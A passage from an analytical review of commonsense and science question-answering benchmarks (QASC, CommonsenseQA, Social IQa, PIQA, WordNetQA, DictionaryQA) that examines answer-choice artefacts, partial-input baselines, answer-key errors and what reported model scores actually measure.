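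The result supports a large improvement but not the absence of shortcuts. On 920 test questions, random guessing would score between about 10% and 15% in 95% of attempts, so the model's 18.0% is clearly above chance. The same model scored 22.4% on the development set. It was small and simple even for its time, and a stronger model might have found more shortcuts. The researchers did not run BERT on the choices alone.

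Mixing two kinds of distractor may give models a clue to the answer. One question asks which substance creates caverns by seeping through rock and dissolving limestone. A worker wrote the right answer, "carbon dioxide in groundwater", and the distractors "oxygen in groundwater", "magma in groundwater" and "pure oxygen". The other four choices come from unrelated questions: "underground systems", "At the peak of a mountain", "basic building blocks of life" and "Something with a head, thorax, and abdomen".

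Three of the choices end with the same two words. A model that learned to prefer choices that resemble one another could narrow the eight choices to three or four without reading the stem. This would not work on the restored questions because they have no distractors written by workers, which may be one reason the odd-one-out model gained so little.

Later models have done no better when given only the answer choices. The three-model vote that Balepur and colleagues ran on OpenBookQA was right on 13% of QASC questions. A single random guess would be right about as often, but a vote of three independent random guesses would be right only about 4% of the time, if a three-way split counted as wrong.

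The details suggest that the models were not just guessing. On about 9% of questions, they chose the right answer and also inferred the missing question, perhaps because the worker's distractors revealed its topic. They chose the right answer but inferred the wrong question on only 4%, which is about what luck would produce. However, these models were not trained on QASC for this test, so they had less opportunity than the odd-one-out model to learn the dataset's quirks.

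### Choices of the wrong type

A test that shows a model only the answer choices cannot detect shortcuts that depend on the question, and using answers to unrelated questions as wrong choices may have created such a shortcut. In the question about caverns, the correct answer must be something that seeps through rock. A reader who doesn't know how caverns form can still rule out "At the peak of a mountain", which answers a "where" question, and "Something with a head, thorax, and abdomen", which describes an insect.

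In a worse example from the paper, the reader must choose the place where organisms have to adapt to salt in the water. The right answer is "estuaries", and the distractors include "interact", "condensing", "aggression", "repaired", "Digestion" and "Deposition". None of these six is a place, so a reader who has never heard of an estuary could still pick it.

*Crowdsourcing Multiple Choice Science Questions* (2017) had warned against distractors that don't fit the context of the question, such as "newspaper" or "bingo" for a question about animals and energy. Khot and colleagues had a reason to take distractors from dissimilar questions anyway, because an answer from a similar question is more likely to be correct. Their models then picked the most convincing candidates, but these may still be poor if all the candidates are.

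Khot and colleagues did not measure how much this raises scores, so any estimate is an inference from a few printed examples. There is some evidence against a large effect on the simplest models. One small neural network that was given both the stems and the choices scored only 17.2%, and a version with better word representations scored 15.2%. But these networks did no better than the model without the stems, so they may have been too weak to detect what type of answer a stem calls for. A direct test would blank out the scientific words in each stem, leaving something like "organisms who live in", and measure how often a strong model still chose the right answer.

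### Can models explain their answers?

QASC's pairs of facts let researchers test whether a model can justify an answer as well as choose it. Jhamtani and Clark (2020), in *Learning to Explain*, built a companion dataset for this called eQASC. They used two-step retrieval to find up to ten pairs of sentences, called chains, for each question and its right answer, for a total of 98,780 chains. Three crowd workers judged whether each chain was a reasonable explanation. A chain counted as valid only if a majority accepted it and both sentences were needed.

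About 26% of the chains were valid, and 76% of the development and test questions had at least one valid chain among their ten. In *Best of Both Worlds*, Storks, Gao and colleagues (2022) compare this with the best accuracy on QASC, by then about 90%, and take the gap as a sign that explaining the answers is harder than choosing them.

The 76% reflects only what one search method found, so it does not show that models used shortcuts on the remaining questions. Every QASC question comes with a pair of facts that a worker chose, and Jhamtani and Clark attribute the missing 24% to the search. When they added the worker's pair to the candidates, one of their models ranked a valid chain first for 82% of questions, up from 54%. Storks and colleagues likewise found that the original search recovered the worker's pair for only 31% of development questions, while a much wider search recovered it for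 46.5%.

If the two figures describe similar questions, the best system was right on at least 14% of questions for which none of the ten chains was valid. It may have found a different pair of facts, learned the answer in training, needed only one fact, or used a shortcut, and the eQASC figures don't show which.

The judgments of whether a chain is valid are also rough, with pairs of workers agreeing 74% of the time. Jhamtani and Clark point out that the same pattern of reasoning can look sound in one case and not in another. Given that cells contain nuclei and proteins are in cells, a worker may accept that proteins are in nuclei. But the same pattern leads from the facts that smog contains ozone and particulates are in smog to the false conclusion that particulates are in ozone. The conclusion about proteins is true but doesn't follow from the two facts, so workers may sometimes have approved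 a chain because they already believed its conclusion.

### Scores then and now

The best model in the 2020 paper scored 73.2% on the test set, about 20 points below the human score of 93%. It was a BERT model with two-step retrieval, fine-tuned on QASC and on 97,000 questions from other tests. By 2022 the best systems had closed most of that gap, reaching the 90% that Storks and colleagues cite.

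More recent results are surprisingly low. The ten models that Balepur and colleagues tested, most released in 2025, averaged about 60% on QASC, compared with 79% on MMLU, a test that includes college-level subjects. Only one of the study's twelve benchmarks, which has graduate-level questions, had a lower average.

These models are unlikely to contain less knowledge of school science than BERT did. The 2020 systems had been trained on thousands of QASC questions and had access to sentences from its corpus, and the 2022 systems probably had similar help. The newer models had only the question and a general prompt. Training on QASC may matter a lot because the test has so many odd choices and awkward stems. Balepur and colleagues judged that 97% of QASC questions broke at least two of their 19 rules for writing exam questions. The models averaged 70% on the other 3%, but that is only about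 30 questions.

Clues in the answer choices seem to explain little of the QASC score. The ten models averaged 76% on questions that the three-model vote had answered from the choices alone and 58% on the others, so removing the first group would lower the overall average by about two points. The study does not report each model's QASC score, so the strongest may have scored much higher than 60%.

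## CommonsenseQA and Social IQa: questions written from graphs of everyday knowledge

OpenBookQA and QASC test school science. CommonsenseQA (2018) and Social IQa (2019) test everyday knowledge, such as where people keep things and how they react to one another. In both, crowd workers wrote the questions starting from a graph, and the researchers had a method for getting distractors that resemble right answers. The method worked better in CommonsenseQA than in Social IQa. People also often disagree about the right answers in both benchmarks, a problem that is less common in science.

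### CommonsenseQA: three questions from one relation

To build *CommonsenseQA*, Talmor, Herzig and colleagues (2018) began with the links in ConceptNet, keeping 22 relations and dropping vague ones such as RelatedTo. They then grouped the links into sets of three that share a starting concept and a relation. In their main example, AtLocation links "river" to "waterfall", "bridge" and "valley".

A crowd worker saw these four words and wrote three questions about rivers, each with a different target as its only right answer:

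- Waterfall: where on a river can you catch water in an upright cup on a sunny day?
- Bridge: where can you stand to watch the water fall and stay dry?
- Valley: where are you if you are crossing the river with wet feet and a dry body?

Each question offers all three targets as choices. The worker added two more distractors, picking one from other ConceptNet concepts with the same relation to "river" and making up the other. For the bridge question, the worker added "stream" and "bottom". With five choices, random guessing gives an expected accuracy of 20%.

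The shared relation makes it hard to choose among the targets without the stem. The same three targets appear in all three questions, and each is right in only one. A model that always picks the same target, such as "waterfall" because it is the longest or most vivid word, is therefore right one time in three, the same as guessing among them.

That protection doesn't extend to the two added distractors, which are never correct within their set. A model that could recognise both without reading the question would score 33.3% by guessing among the remaining choices, and one that could recognise only the invented distractor would score 25%.

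Related distractors also make the whole item harder. A fine-tuned BERT-large, the larger version of Google's 2018 model, scored 55.9% on the test set. When Talmor and colleagues replaced the distractors with random ConceptNet concepts, the model scored 92.3%. The model saw the stem both times, so the gap doesn't measure clues in the answer choices alone. Much of it probably comes from how badly random concepts fit the question.

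The sets of three may have created a new shortcut. The researchers divided the questions at random between training and test data, so questions from one set can end up in both. If the waterfall and bridge questions are in the training data, a program could work out by elimination that the answer to the third is "valley", without reading it. But the trained models of 2018 scored, on average, five points lower on this random split than on one that kept all the questions about a concept together. Talmor and colleagues suspect that the models memorised one answer for each concept and repeated it where it was wrong.

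A question's stem can also contain clues to the right choice. The researchers told workers to avoid giveaway words, such as "open" when the answer is "door", but still found surface clues in 35% of the 100 development questions they examined. One asks what a person who laughs at a surprise has a good sense of, and the answer is "humor". BERT-large correctly answered 77.7% of the questions with surface clues, but only 23.8% of those in which the right answer has to meet two conditions and a distractor meets just one.

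The ConceptNet relation behind a question is also a poor guide to what the question tests, because workers never saw the relation's name. "What do audiences clap for?" came from an AtLocation link but is about social convention. Location links produced 47% of the questions, but a model that fails on one of them doesn't necessarily lack knowledge of places.

### Social IQa: right answers to a different question

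Some of the researchers who built ATOMIC also created Social IQa, which has 37,588 questions with three choices each. *SocialIQA* (Sap, Rashkin and colleagues, 2019) used ATOMIC's events and nine types of inference as starting points. According to *Neural Theory-of-Mind?* (2022), six of the nine types concern the person who acts, and three concern how other people are affected. Each type has its own question form, and *COSMO* (2020) lists the pairs. For example, "Why did [someone] do this?" corresponds to ATOMIC's xIntent relation, and "How would others feel as a result?" corresponds to oReact.

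The process for one item goes like this:

1. A worker turns an event from ATOMIC into a sentence, such as "Alex spilled food all over the floor."
2. A program supplies a question form, such as what Alex will want to do next.
3. A second worker adds detail to the sentence to make a context, edits the question, and writes two right answers and two wrong ones.
4. Other workers see the same context with a different question, such as what Alex needed to do before this, and write two right answers to that.
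5. A program picks one right answer to the original question. From the four wrong ones, it picks the two that the right answer least implies.
6. Several people answer the finished item, and the researchers keep it if a majority agrees on an answer.

In the finished example, the right answer is "mop up". The answers from step 4 are "have slippery hands" and "get ready to eat". Both make sense for someone who spills food, but they describe what happens before the spill.

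Step 4 targets an artefact like the one Schwartz and colleagues found in the story cloze task, where people wrote differently when they were trying to be wrong. A worker who answers a different question is trying to be right, so the answer should have the style of a right answer. Sap and colleagues checked this with a dictionary that rates words for pleasantness, intensity and dominance. The borrowed answers differed from the right ones by at most a tenth of a standard deviation, while the deliberately wrong answers differed more in pleasantness and dominance.

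The final dataset still had artefacts, or at least cues that a model could use without the stem. The table shows the scores of a fine-tuned BERT-large on the development set with parts of each item hidden.

| What the model received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 33.3% |
| Choices only | 45.5% |
| Choices and context | 52.1% |
| Choices and question | 52.7% |
| Everything | 66.0% |
| People, with everything | 86.9% |

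When the model saw only the answer choices, it scored 12 points above guessing, which is more than a third of its advantage with the full input. On 1,954 questions, that gap is too large to be luck. Sap and colleagues read these results as confirmation that the model needs both the context and the question, and it does need both to reach its full score.

One likely reason is that borrowing was only half of the method. Step 5 could pick both deliberately wrong answers, leaving an item with no borrowed ones. In the spilled-food example, the distractor "run around in the mess" describes something few adults want to do in any context. The 45.5% is what remained after the researchers used a style classifier to remove easy items from the development and test sets.

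Borrowed answers can also create a grammatical shortcut that requires the question but not the context. One item asks what Kai will want to do next after buying something online, and one of the choices is "wanted to save money on shipping". The past tense suggests that this choice answers a question about Kai's motives instead. Such mismatches may partly explain why adding the question raised accuracy by seven points even with the context hidden. However, the model still chose some answers that fit the wrong time or person, such as arriving at a hotel after checking in.

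### Four stress tests

*Shortcutted Commonsense* (Branco et al., 2021) tested how far models rely on shortcuts in CommonsenseQA and in three benchmarks that were not written from a knowledge graph: ARC, PIQA and ARCT. ARC consists of questions from school science exams, and the study used its harder set. Each PIQA question gives a practical goal, such as filtering water on a camping trip, and offers two solutions. Each ARCT question gives a claim and a reason for it, and the model picks which of two unstated assumptions connects them.

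The researchers fine-tuned five models on each benchmark and chose two for the stress tests. RoBERTa-Large, a successor to BERT, was the strongest overall. COMET(BART) had extra training on a later version of ATOMIC, which they hoped would make it less dependent on shortcuts.

The table gives accuracy for RoBERTa first and COMET(BART) second. The last column gives the share of test questions containing a run of words also found in the models' training text.

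| Benchmark and hidden part | Chance | Whole item | Part hidden | After word substitution | Overlap with training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (question) | 20% | 73.8 / 72.7% | 21.8 / 18.4% | 53.6 / 50.1% | 5.1% |
| PIQA (goal) | 50% | 79.5 / 79.4% | 73.5 / 72.4% | 30.6 / 28.6% | 13.2% |
| ARC (question) | 25% | 43.5 / 42.2% | 24.5 / 34.4% | 15.7 / 10.7% | 1.2% |
| ARCT (reason) | 50% | 83.1 / 79.5% | 78.5 / 78.2% | 47.6 / 51.2% | 0% |

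The researchers trained the models again with part of each item missing. On CommonsenseQA's 1,221 development questions, both scores from the answer choices alone are within the range that random guessing would produce (about 18% to 22%). On PIQA, RoBERTa scored only six points lower without the goal, so it kept about 80% of its advantage over guessing.

**Word substitution.** The program TextFooler replaced words with close synonyms until the model's answer changed or no acceptable swaps remained. In one ARC item, changing "ability" to "capacity" in a single choice was enough to change the answer. Accuracy fell by 20 to 23 points on CommonsenseQA, the smallest drop of the four benchmarks, and by about 50 on PIQA. Branco and colleagues took large drops as a sign of shortcuts, because a synonym should not change the answer of a model that understands the question. But the program searches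 for swaps that cause errors, and longer texts give it more words to replace. CommonsenseQA's answers average only 1.5 words, which may explain some of its apparent robustness. The swaps can also damage the grammar or change the meaning.

A model might have memorised the answers if test questions appeared in its training text, a problem called contamination. RoBERTa scored 72.6% on the CommonsenseQA questions with overlapping text and 73.9% on the rest, so copying didn't help there. On PIQA it did slightly better on the overlapping questions (83.5%), but it still scored 78.9% on the others, so memorised text does not explain its result. The gap was much larger on ARC (71.4% against 43.2%), but only 14 ARC questions had overlapping text. The search for overlaps could find only matching runs of words in the text collections that the researchers checked.

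In the last test, Branco and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on one benchmark and evaluated it on the others without further training. The model trained on CommonsenseQA scored 68.7% on PIQA, 62.7% on ARCT and 38.4% on ARC, the best transfer result on each. They suggest that CommonsenseQA has fewer artefacts to distract a model, but they also note that it covers a very broad range of topics, which would help by itself. The PIQA-trained model's score of 55.2% on CommonsenseQA, far above chance, complicates their account, because training on a benchmark that looks full of shortcuts did not prevent the model from using more general knowledge.

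### What could explain the PIQA result

Having found signs of shortcuts, Branco and colleagues looked for the clues themselves. They measured whether single words or pairs of words gave away the right choice, using three quantities for each word:

- applicability: the number of items in which the word occurs in exactly one choice
- productivity: the share of those items in which that choice is right
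- coverage: applicability divided by the total number of items

A word is useful if its productivity is higher than chance, and the gain from always following it is coverage × (productivity − chance). In CommonsenseQA, "store" has 7% coverage and 24% productivity, so a model that chose the answer containing it whenever possible would gain 0.07 × (0.24 − 0.20), or about 0.3 percentage points. The most common useful word in PIQA, "a", would add 0.2 points, while the PIQA model without the goal scored 23.5 points above chance.

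The search therefore ruled out a few strong telltale words as the explanation but did not find another. Branco and colleagues suggest that the models may have used combinations of words or patterns in their internal representations. This is plausible, since even in SNLI a model has to add up many weak clues.

The other possible explanation is knowledge. A reader who hasn't seen the goal may still recognize that a PIQA solution is unworkable, because the two solutions often reveal the goal. In the camping example, one solution is a household water jug with a filter and the other is coffee filters for use outdoors, so a reader can guess that the goal is to get clean water away from home. Branco and colleagues say the wrong solutions are not absurd enough for common sense to rule them out without the goal, but a solution can be unworkable without being absurd. Later studies test whether current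 language models answer by reconstructing the question from the solutions.

The CommonsenseQA result is easier to interpret, because two capable models trained on thousands of sets of choices and learned nothing useful from them. It supports the claim that the shared relation removed most of the choices-only clues that fine-tuned models of 2021 could find. It does not show that starting from a graph removed them. Social IQa also started from a graph, yet its choices-only accuracy was 12 points above chance, while RoBERTa's choices-only accuracy was at chance on ARC, which did not start from a graph. The short answers in CommonsenseQA may matter as much as the shared relation, since one or two words leave little room for differences in style.

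Some clues may remain even when a baseline scores at chance. On ARC, RoBERTa scored no better than chance when given only the answer choices, while COMET(BART) beat chance by nine points. Neither model seems to have learned the elimination trick for CommonsenseQA's sets of three. Ten workers also wrote more than 85% of the questions, and Branco and colleagues cite earlier work in which models learned the habits of workers who had contributed to both the training and test sets.

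### When the official answer is doubtful

A benchmark with no shortcuts can still give misleading scores if its answer key is wrong. To check the answer keys of CommonsenseQA and Social IQa, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues sampled 125 questions from each benchmark for *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning* (2024). Five people rated how plausible each of the 1,000 answer choices was, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). They saw one choice at a time, and nobody rated two choices from the same question.

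For 28 of the 125 questions from each benchmark (22.4%), the official answer did not have the highest average rating. One Social IQa question asks how Ash will feel after retaking a failed test and redeeming themselves. "Proud" had an average rating of 4.8, compared with 4.2 for "relieved" and 3.6 for "accomplished", but it is not the official answer.

The ratings don't establish that 22.4% of the official answers are wrong. Across all the Social IQa questions, the top-rated choice averaged 3.98 and the official answer 3.86. All of that difference comes from the flagged questions, where the gap therefore averages about half a point. With five raters, a total change of two or three points would often have reversed the order. The figures for CommonsenseQA are similar.

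Palta and colleagues also asked five to ten people to choose the best answer after seeing all the choices. The majority choice matched the answer key on over 87% of questions in both benchmarks, and still matched it on about 70% of the flagged questions. Comparing choices is closer to the task in the test, and by that measure the key is doubtful for roughly one question in eight or nine.

Palta and colleagues examined all 56 flagged questions and found that most were ambiguous or had choices that did not fit the question. One from CommonsenseQA asks what a person would need to do if their captain dies at sea, and offers "cross street", "have a party", "experience life", "cross road" and "man crew". In a Social IQa item, Skylar goes back to check the stove, and the question is what Skylar needs to do before this. Two of the three choices are "anxious" and "good", which answer a question about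 feelings. Borrowing answers from other questions makes this kind of mismatch more likely. The researchers also examined 56 unflagged questions and found no prominent fault in most of them.

Qian, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *VarBench*, found more errors while they were writing new choices for CommonsenseQA. They list 29 faulty questions in its development set, or 2.4%. Some examples:

- A doctor's patient has recovered, and "healthy" is both the official answer and one of the distractors.
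- The thing to wear when hiking is "shin splints", which is an injury.
- Jan measures a high current and suspects that the wires have too much "resistance", although high resistance lowers the current.
- A question reads "What does a person with a what likely do?", apparently because someone mistyped "watch".

This figure is much lower than the other estimates because Qian and colleagues did not conduct a systematic audit. Their list also mixes wrong answer keys with harmless problems, such as a misspelled "briefcase".

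CommonsenseQA's quality check let many such items through. Two people answered each question, and Talmor and colleagues kept it if at least one of them chose the official answer. If people are evenly split between the official answer and one other choice, a question has a 75% chance of passing. If both checkers guess at random among the five choices, the chance is still 36%. OpenBookQA required four out of five people to answer correctly.

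### Can a model learn a doubtful key?

An error in the answer key should lower the score of a model with good common sense, but a model that has learned what the key tends to contain can avoid losing those points. One CommonsenseQA question is where you may be if you are buying pork chops at a corner shop. Most people would probably pick "town", but the official answer is "Iowa". The answer came from ConceptNet, so the graph must link something in the question to Iowa. A model that has learned such links, from the graph or from thousands of questions written from it, may choose Iowa for reasons unrelated to common sense.

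The starting link can rule out only one of the five choices, the invented distractor, because ConceptNet gives the three targets and the other added distractor the same relation to the starting concept. TAU NLP, the Tel Aviv University group behind the benchmark, warns on its *CommonsenseQA LeaderBoard* that models using ConceptNet might filter out this distractor and face only four choices. The group later stopped accepting submissions from such models. The advantage would be modest. If a model can answer 70% of the questions and picks at random on the rest, removing one distractor raises its expected score from 76% to 77.5%.

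Links from the other words in the stem could reveal more. In *GNN is a Counter?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) studied systems that combined a language model with a neural network for reasoning over ConceptNet. They replaced the network with a program that in effect counts the links around the concepts in the question and a choice, giving some types of link more weight than others. The counter had about 3,000 adjustable numbers, while the networks it replaced had 547,000 to 2.8 million, yet it scored higher on both CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA.

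The networks had evidently been doing little real reasoning. The counter also worked on OpenBookQA, whose questions don't come from ConceptNet, so its success isn't due only to how CommonsenseQA was made. But Wang and colleagues did not test it separately on questions with doubtful answer keys.

Some other evidence also points to the graph. In the 2018 study, a simple program picked the choice whose words were closest in meaning to those in the stem. It scored 29.1% with word representations built partly from ConceptNet and 22.3% with representations built from ordinary text. But among models trained on the questions, those using the ConceptNet representations did slightly worse. In the Branco study, extra training on the later version of ATOMIC lowered BART's CommonsenseQA score from 73.8% to 71.8%.

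If models had learned the doubtful parts of the answer key, they should do unusually well on the questions that Palta and colleagues flagged. In general they did not. Nine language models averaged 53.8% on the flagged Social IQa questions, compared with 71.2% for people, and 63.4% on the flagged CommonsenseQA questions, compared with 70.4% for people. One model, Yi 9B, beat people on both, but only by about one question out of fewer than 30. However, none of these models had been fine-tuned on the benchmarks for the study, and fine-tuned models have the best opportunity to learn the key.

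Qian and colleagues instead had a language model write new right and wrong choices for each CommonsenseQA question, which experts then checked. Average accuracy for 15 small open models fell from 73.3% to 69.1%, while shuffling the original choices made no difference. The models may have memorised some official answers or the associations behind them, or the new wrong choices may have been harder.

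So graph associations help to predict the answers, but none of these studies has shown that they help on questions where the answer key is wrong. A direct test would be to fine-tune a model on CommonsenseQA and check whether it moved towards the official answer on questions where most people choose a different one. The same test on Social IQa would look for its workers' habits, because the workers wrote the correct answers themselves and took only the events and question types from ATOMIC.

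### Scores since 2018

Models had nearly caught up with people on both benchmarks by 2024.

| Model and year of test | CommonsenseQA | Social IQa |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-large, fine-tuned (2018 and 2019) | 55.9% | 64.5% |
| LLaMA-2 70B (2024) | 80.9% | 80.9% |
| GPT-4 (2024) | 84.3% | 81.7% |
| Yi 34B (2024) | 86.1% | 87.0% |
| People (2024) | 87.4% | 89.1% |

The 2024 rows come from Palta and colleagues, who gave the models ten worked examples and tested them on at most 125 questions per benchmark. Each score could be off by six or seven points, so the order of the top models means little. On CommonsenseQA's full development set, the small open models that Qian and colleagues tested in 2024 scored between 60.4% and 87.8%. The best, OpenChat 3.5, fell to 81.3% with the new choices.

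Much stronger models have replaced all of these, but the two benchmarks have little room left to measure the improvement. The majority choice of a group of people matches the answer key only 87% to 89% of the time. If a model scores 95%, the total score doesn't show whether it is better than people at working out what unclear questions mean or better at predicting which answers the benchmark's makers marked as right.

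## WordNetQA and DictionaryQA: questions generated entirely by template

Many of the artefacts in benchmarks like OpenBookQA came from the habits of crowd workers. In WordNetQA and DictionaryQA, a program wrote every question and chose every answer, so any artefact must come from the knowledge base or from the program's rules.

Richardson and Sabharwal built the two datasets as probes, tests of a single kind of knowledge that a model should already have. School science exams constantly rely on knowing what words mean and which categories things belong to. If a model does well on those exams but fails a probe of definitions, it probably answered some exam questions correctly without relying on what the words mean.

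### From triple to question

WordNet contains about 117,000 concepts. Each has a definition, and about 33,000 also have an example sentence. The program represents all this as triples, each made up of a relation, a source concept and a target. Three of the triples needed for a question about trousers are:

- (is a type of, trousers, garment)
- (has the example, trousers, "he had a sharp crease in his trousers")
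- (has the definition, garment, "an article of clothing")

Two functions turn triples into a five-choice item. The first, GEN, fills in a question template and returns the stem and the right answer. For an "is a type of" question, the template gives an example sentence containing the word and asks what the word is a type of. The right answer is the more general concept, followed by its definition. The example sentence shows which meaning of the word is intended. In "cashed a check at the bank", for instance, "bank" can't mean a river bank.

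The program also follows chains of links. In WordNet, trousers are a type of garment, and further up the chain they are also clothing, consumer goods and commodities. Each of these four is the right answer to a separate question. For a concept c, the paper defines two sets:

- HOPS(c, ↑): every concept that the program can reach by going up one or more links from c
- HOPS(c, ↓): every concept that it can reach by going down

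The default limit is five hops.

The second function, DISTR, picks four distractors that are close to the concept in WordNet. For "is a type of" questions, it looks in two places. One is below the concept, in HOPS(c, ↓), which for trousers would include jeans. The other is beside it, in what the paper calls the sister family. This consists of the other concepts directly under the same parent, such as skirts, and can extend to the concepts below those, such as miniskirts. A finished item might look like this, with each choice's definition left out:

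In "he had a sharp crease in his trousers", trousers are a type of what? (A) jeans (B) skirt (C) garment (D) miniskirt (E) sweater

"Jeans" tests whether the model can identify the direction of the relation, since jeans are a kind of trousers. "Skirt" tests whether it can tell the category that trousers belong to from another member of that category.

WordNetQA has three other types of question. The first reverses the relation and asks for a more specific kind. For example, given the sentence "they awaited her arrival", it asks which choice is a kind of arrival, and the right answer is "crash landing". The second asks for the definition of a word in a sentence, and the third gives a definition and asks for the matching words. For these last two types, the distractors come from broader concepts, narrower concepts and concepts that share the same parent.

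The program also produces several versions of many questions, with distractors that are close, further away or random. This turns about 86,000 questions into 310,000 items.

DictionaryQA is smaller, with about 7,000 questions. It uses GCIDE, a free dictionary based largely on the 1913 edition of Webster's. GCIDE has no "is a type of" links, so the questions only ask which definition fits a word in an example sentence. The distractors are the word's other definitions, plus random definitions if there are too few.

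People checked only a small part of the generated questions. For the definition and synonym questions, five crowd workers answered each of 500 random test questions, and the majority answer matched the program's on 91.2% of definition questions and 87.4% of synonym questions. In the remaining cases, roughly one in ten, either the word was hard or the question was faulty. On the other three types, people scored about 96%, but only after the researchers had removed questions that people got wrong.

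### Scores without the question

The table shows test scores for RoBERTa, the strongest model in the 2020 study. The choices-only version was trained on 3,000 items of each type with the stems removed. The next two columns show a version that was given whole items and had been trained on about 35,000 science exam questions, first before any training on the probes and then after training on up to 3,000 probe items. The chance level is 20%.

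| Type of question | Choices only | Whole item, no probe training | Whole item, after probe training | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | 28.6% | 77.1% | 89.3% | 91.2% |
| Synonym | 40.1% | 64.2% | 81.3% | 87.4% |
| "Is a type of" | 57.3% | 71.0% | 87.7% | 96% |
| More specific kind | 37.5% | 58.6% | 89.4% | 95.5% |
| Word sense (DictionaryQA) | 31.7% | 55.1% | 85.9% | 95.6% |

Richardson and Sabharwal conclude that, except on the "is a type of" questions, the choices-only models did poorly and the distractors had only limited biases. This is a fair description of the definition questions, but it understates the bias in the synonym questions, where the model scored twice the chance level without seeing what it was supposed to match.

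The researchers also take the poor scores of small, older neural networks, even with the whole item, as a sign that the probes are largely free of obvious artefacts, but those networks were evidently too weak to find the artefact. The best of them scored 51.5% on the "is a type of" questions, less than RoBERTa scored from the choices alone. The choices-only version of an older network scored 46.0% on the same questions, 11 points below RoBERTa's choices-only score. The researchers sensibly recommend using the best available model even for a partial-input baseline.

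### Is the right answer just the most general one?

Richardson and Sabharwal tried to remove the bias from the "is a type of" questions by filtering the data and by keeping the training and test sets from sharing correct answers or types of distractor. Neither method removed it, and they say its nature remains unclear.

Their distractor rule suggests an explanation, although this is an inference that they did not test. The right answer always comes from above the concept in WordNet, while the close distractors come from below or beside it. If the concept is trousers, a skirt is on the same level, and jeans and miniskirts are one level lower. Unless an item contains random distractors, the right answer should nearly always be the most general option. A model could pick "garment" over "jeans", "skirt", "miniskirt" and "sweater" without knowing that the question was about trousers.

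The scores on the other types of question mostly fit this explanation. When a question asks for a more specific kind, the right answer is below the concept, but members of the sister family can be just as far down. Picking the most specific term should therefore work less well, and the choices-only score is 37.5%. In a definition question, the right answer has distractors both above and below it, so neither the most general nor the most specific choice is a good guess, and the choices-only score is only 28.6%. The exception is the synonym questions, which use the same sources of distractors as the definition questions but have a choices-only score of 40.1%, so they must have some other artefact.

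Levy, Remus and colleagues had earlier found a similar shortcut in a simpler task, judging whether one word implies another, as "cat" implies "animal" (*Do Supervised Distributional Methods Really Learn Lexical Inference Relations?*, 2015). On four of five datasets, a classifier given only the second word came within five points of the best classifier. The researchers then mixed up the true pairs to make false ones, such as "banana" with "animal", and the classifiers accepted these almost as readily as the true pairs. By the researchers' fitted line, a classifier that recognised 80% of the true pairs would also accept about 75% of the false ones. They concluded that the classifiers had learned which words tend to be categories and had largely ignored whether the first word belonged to the category.

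This could also explain why using different answers in the training and test sets did not help. It stops a model from memorising that "garment" is often right, but a model that has learned what category words have in common can apply this to words it has never seen as answers. *Hypernyms under Siege* (2016) suggests that classifiers did something similar on a dataset in which no word appeared twice in the same position, and that they may have learned which regions of the space of word meanings contain typical categories.

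If the explanation is right, RoBERTa's score of 57.3% without the stem seems low. One possible reason is that random distractors can break the rule, since "furniture" is about as general as "garment". The model also had to learn to judge generality from 3,000 items, and WordNet's hierarchy doesn't always match people's sense of which word is broader. Alternatively, the explanation may be incomplete. Measuring how often the choice nearest the top of WordNet is right could settle much of this. Another test would be to add more general distractors, which should lower the choices-only score towards 20%.

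The paper's text attributes the scores of over 60% on the development set to models that compare the choices with one another, but its results table lists them under models that score each choice by itself. If the table is correct, the clue to the answer is in the individual choices, as it would be if the models were scoring terms by how general they are. A model that compares the choices could do even better, because it could use the fact that a skirt, a sweater and a miniskirt are all garments to infer that "garment" is the category.

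### The missing example sentences

The first version of DictionaryQA had a larger artefact. A model given only the answer choices scored 56%, almost three times chance. In this case, the researchers found much of the cause.

In one example, the paper shows three definitions of "gift": a present, a bribe, and a talent. Only the talent definition has example phrases, such as "a gift for speaking". Every question needs an example phrase, so the talent definition must be the right answer and the other two can only be distractors.

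Throughout the dataset, right answers came from entries with examples, while many distractors came from entries without them. This matters because the definitions in the two kinds of entry apparently read differently. Richardson and Sabharwal call the correlation surprising and do not say how the definitions differ. Perhaps the dictionary's editors gave examples mainly for certain kinds of meaning, or wrote the definitions with examples in a different style.

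After the researchers filtered out distractors from entries without examples, the same model scored 35.0% on the development set and 32.1% on the test set. This removed most of the artefact, but the model still scored above chance.

The filter probably made some questions easier. If it removed every definition without an example, the "gift" question would lose both distractors shown in the paper, and the program might have to replace them with random definitions. A model could rule those out just by noticing that they are unrelated to gifts or speaking, and a choices-only baseline would not reveal this shortcut.

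### What the models of 2020 could do

Given both the question and the answer choices, and without training on the probes, RoBERTa averaged between 55% and 77%, well above chance. But its accuracy varied widely between versions of a question. In one comparison, it fell from 88% with random distractors to 64% with distractors one hop above or below the concept. The model could often identify roughly what a word was about without being able to distinguish its meaning from a neighbouring one. Random distractors also made CommonsenseQA much easier.

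Accuracy also fell as the number of hops rose. On questions that ask for a more specific kind, with the nearest sister concepts as distractors, it dropped from 47% at one hop to 15% at four. Guessing would score 20%, so the model probably favored wrong answers. A concept four levels down may be an obscure word with little obvious connection to the starting concept, while a sister concept is closely related to it, so a model that picks the most closely related choice would do worse than guessing. The drop may therefore come partly from a preference for related words and partly from unfamiliar vocabulary, as well as from difficulty in chaining facts.

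Accuracy on "is a type of" questions also fell as the number of hops increased. More hops make the correct answer more general, so a model that used the shortcut of choosing the most general term should have scored higher on those questions. The drop is some evidence that the model was not relying on this shortcut before it was trained on the probes.

On the unfiltered development set, the shortcut was more useful to RoBERTa than the knowledge it already had. The model scored 62.3% on "is a type of" questions after training on the choices alone, but only 53.2% when given whole items with no probe training. On the test set, the choices-only score was the lower one, at 57.3% against 71.0%. The most likely reason for the reversal is that the researchers had removed test questions that people got wrong. Removing faulty questions helps a model that reads them, but may make little difference to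 one that sees only the choices.

### Inoculation

A model may score low before any training on the probes because it doesn't know the facts or because the templates' odd wording confuses it. To separate these causes, Richardson and Sabharwal briefly fine-tuned the model on at most 3,000 probe items, a method called inoculation. This should be enough for the model to learn the question format but not WordNet's content.

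Training on only 100 examples raised RoBERTa's accuracy from 59% to 77% on one set of questions, which asked for a concept two hops below the starting one and had random distractors. A hundred examples can't teach a model much about thousands of other concepts, so the researchers take this gain as strong evidence that RoBERTa already had the knowledge.

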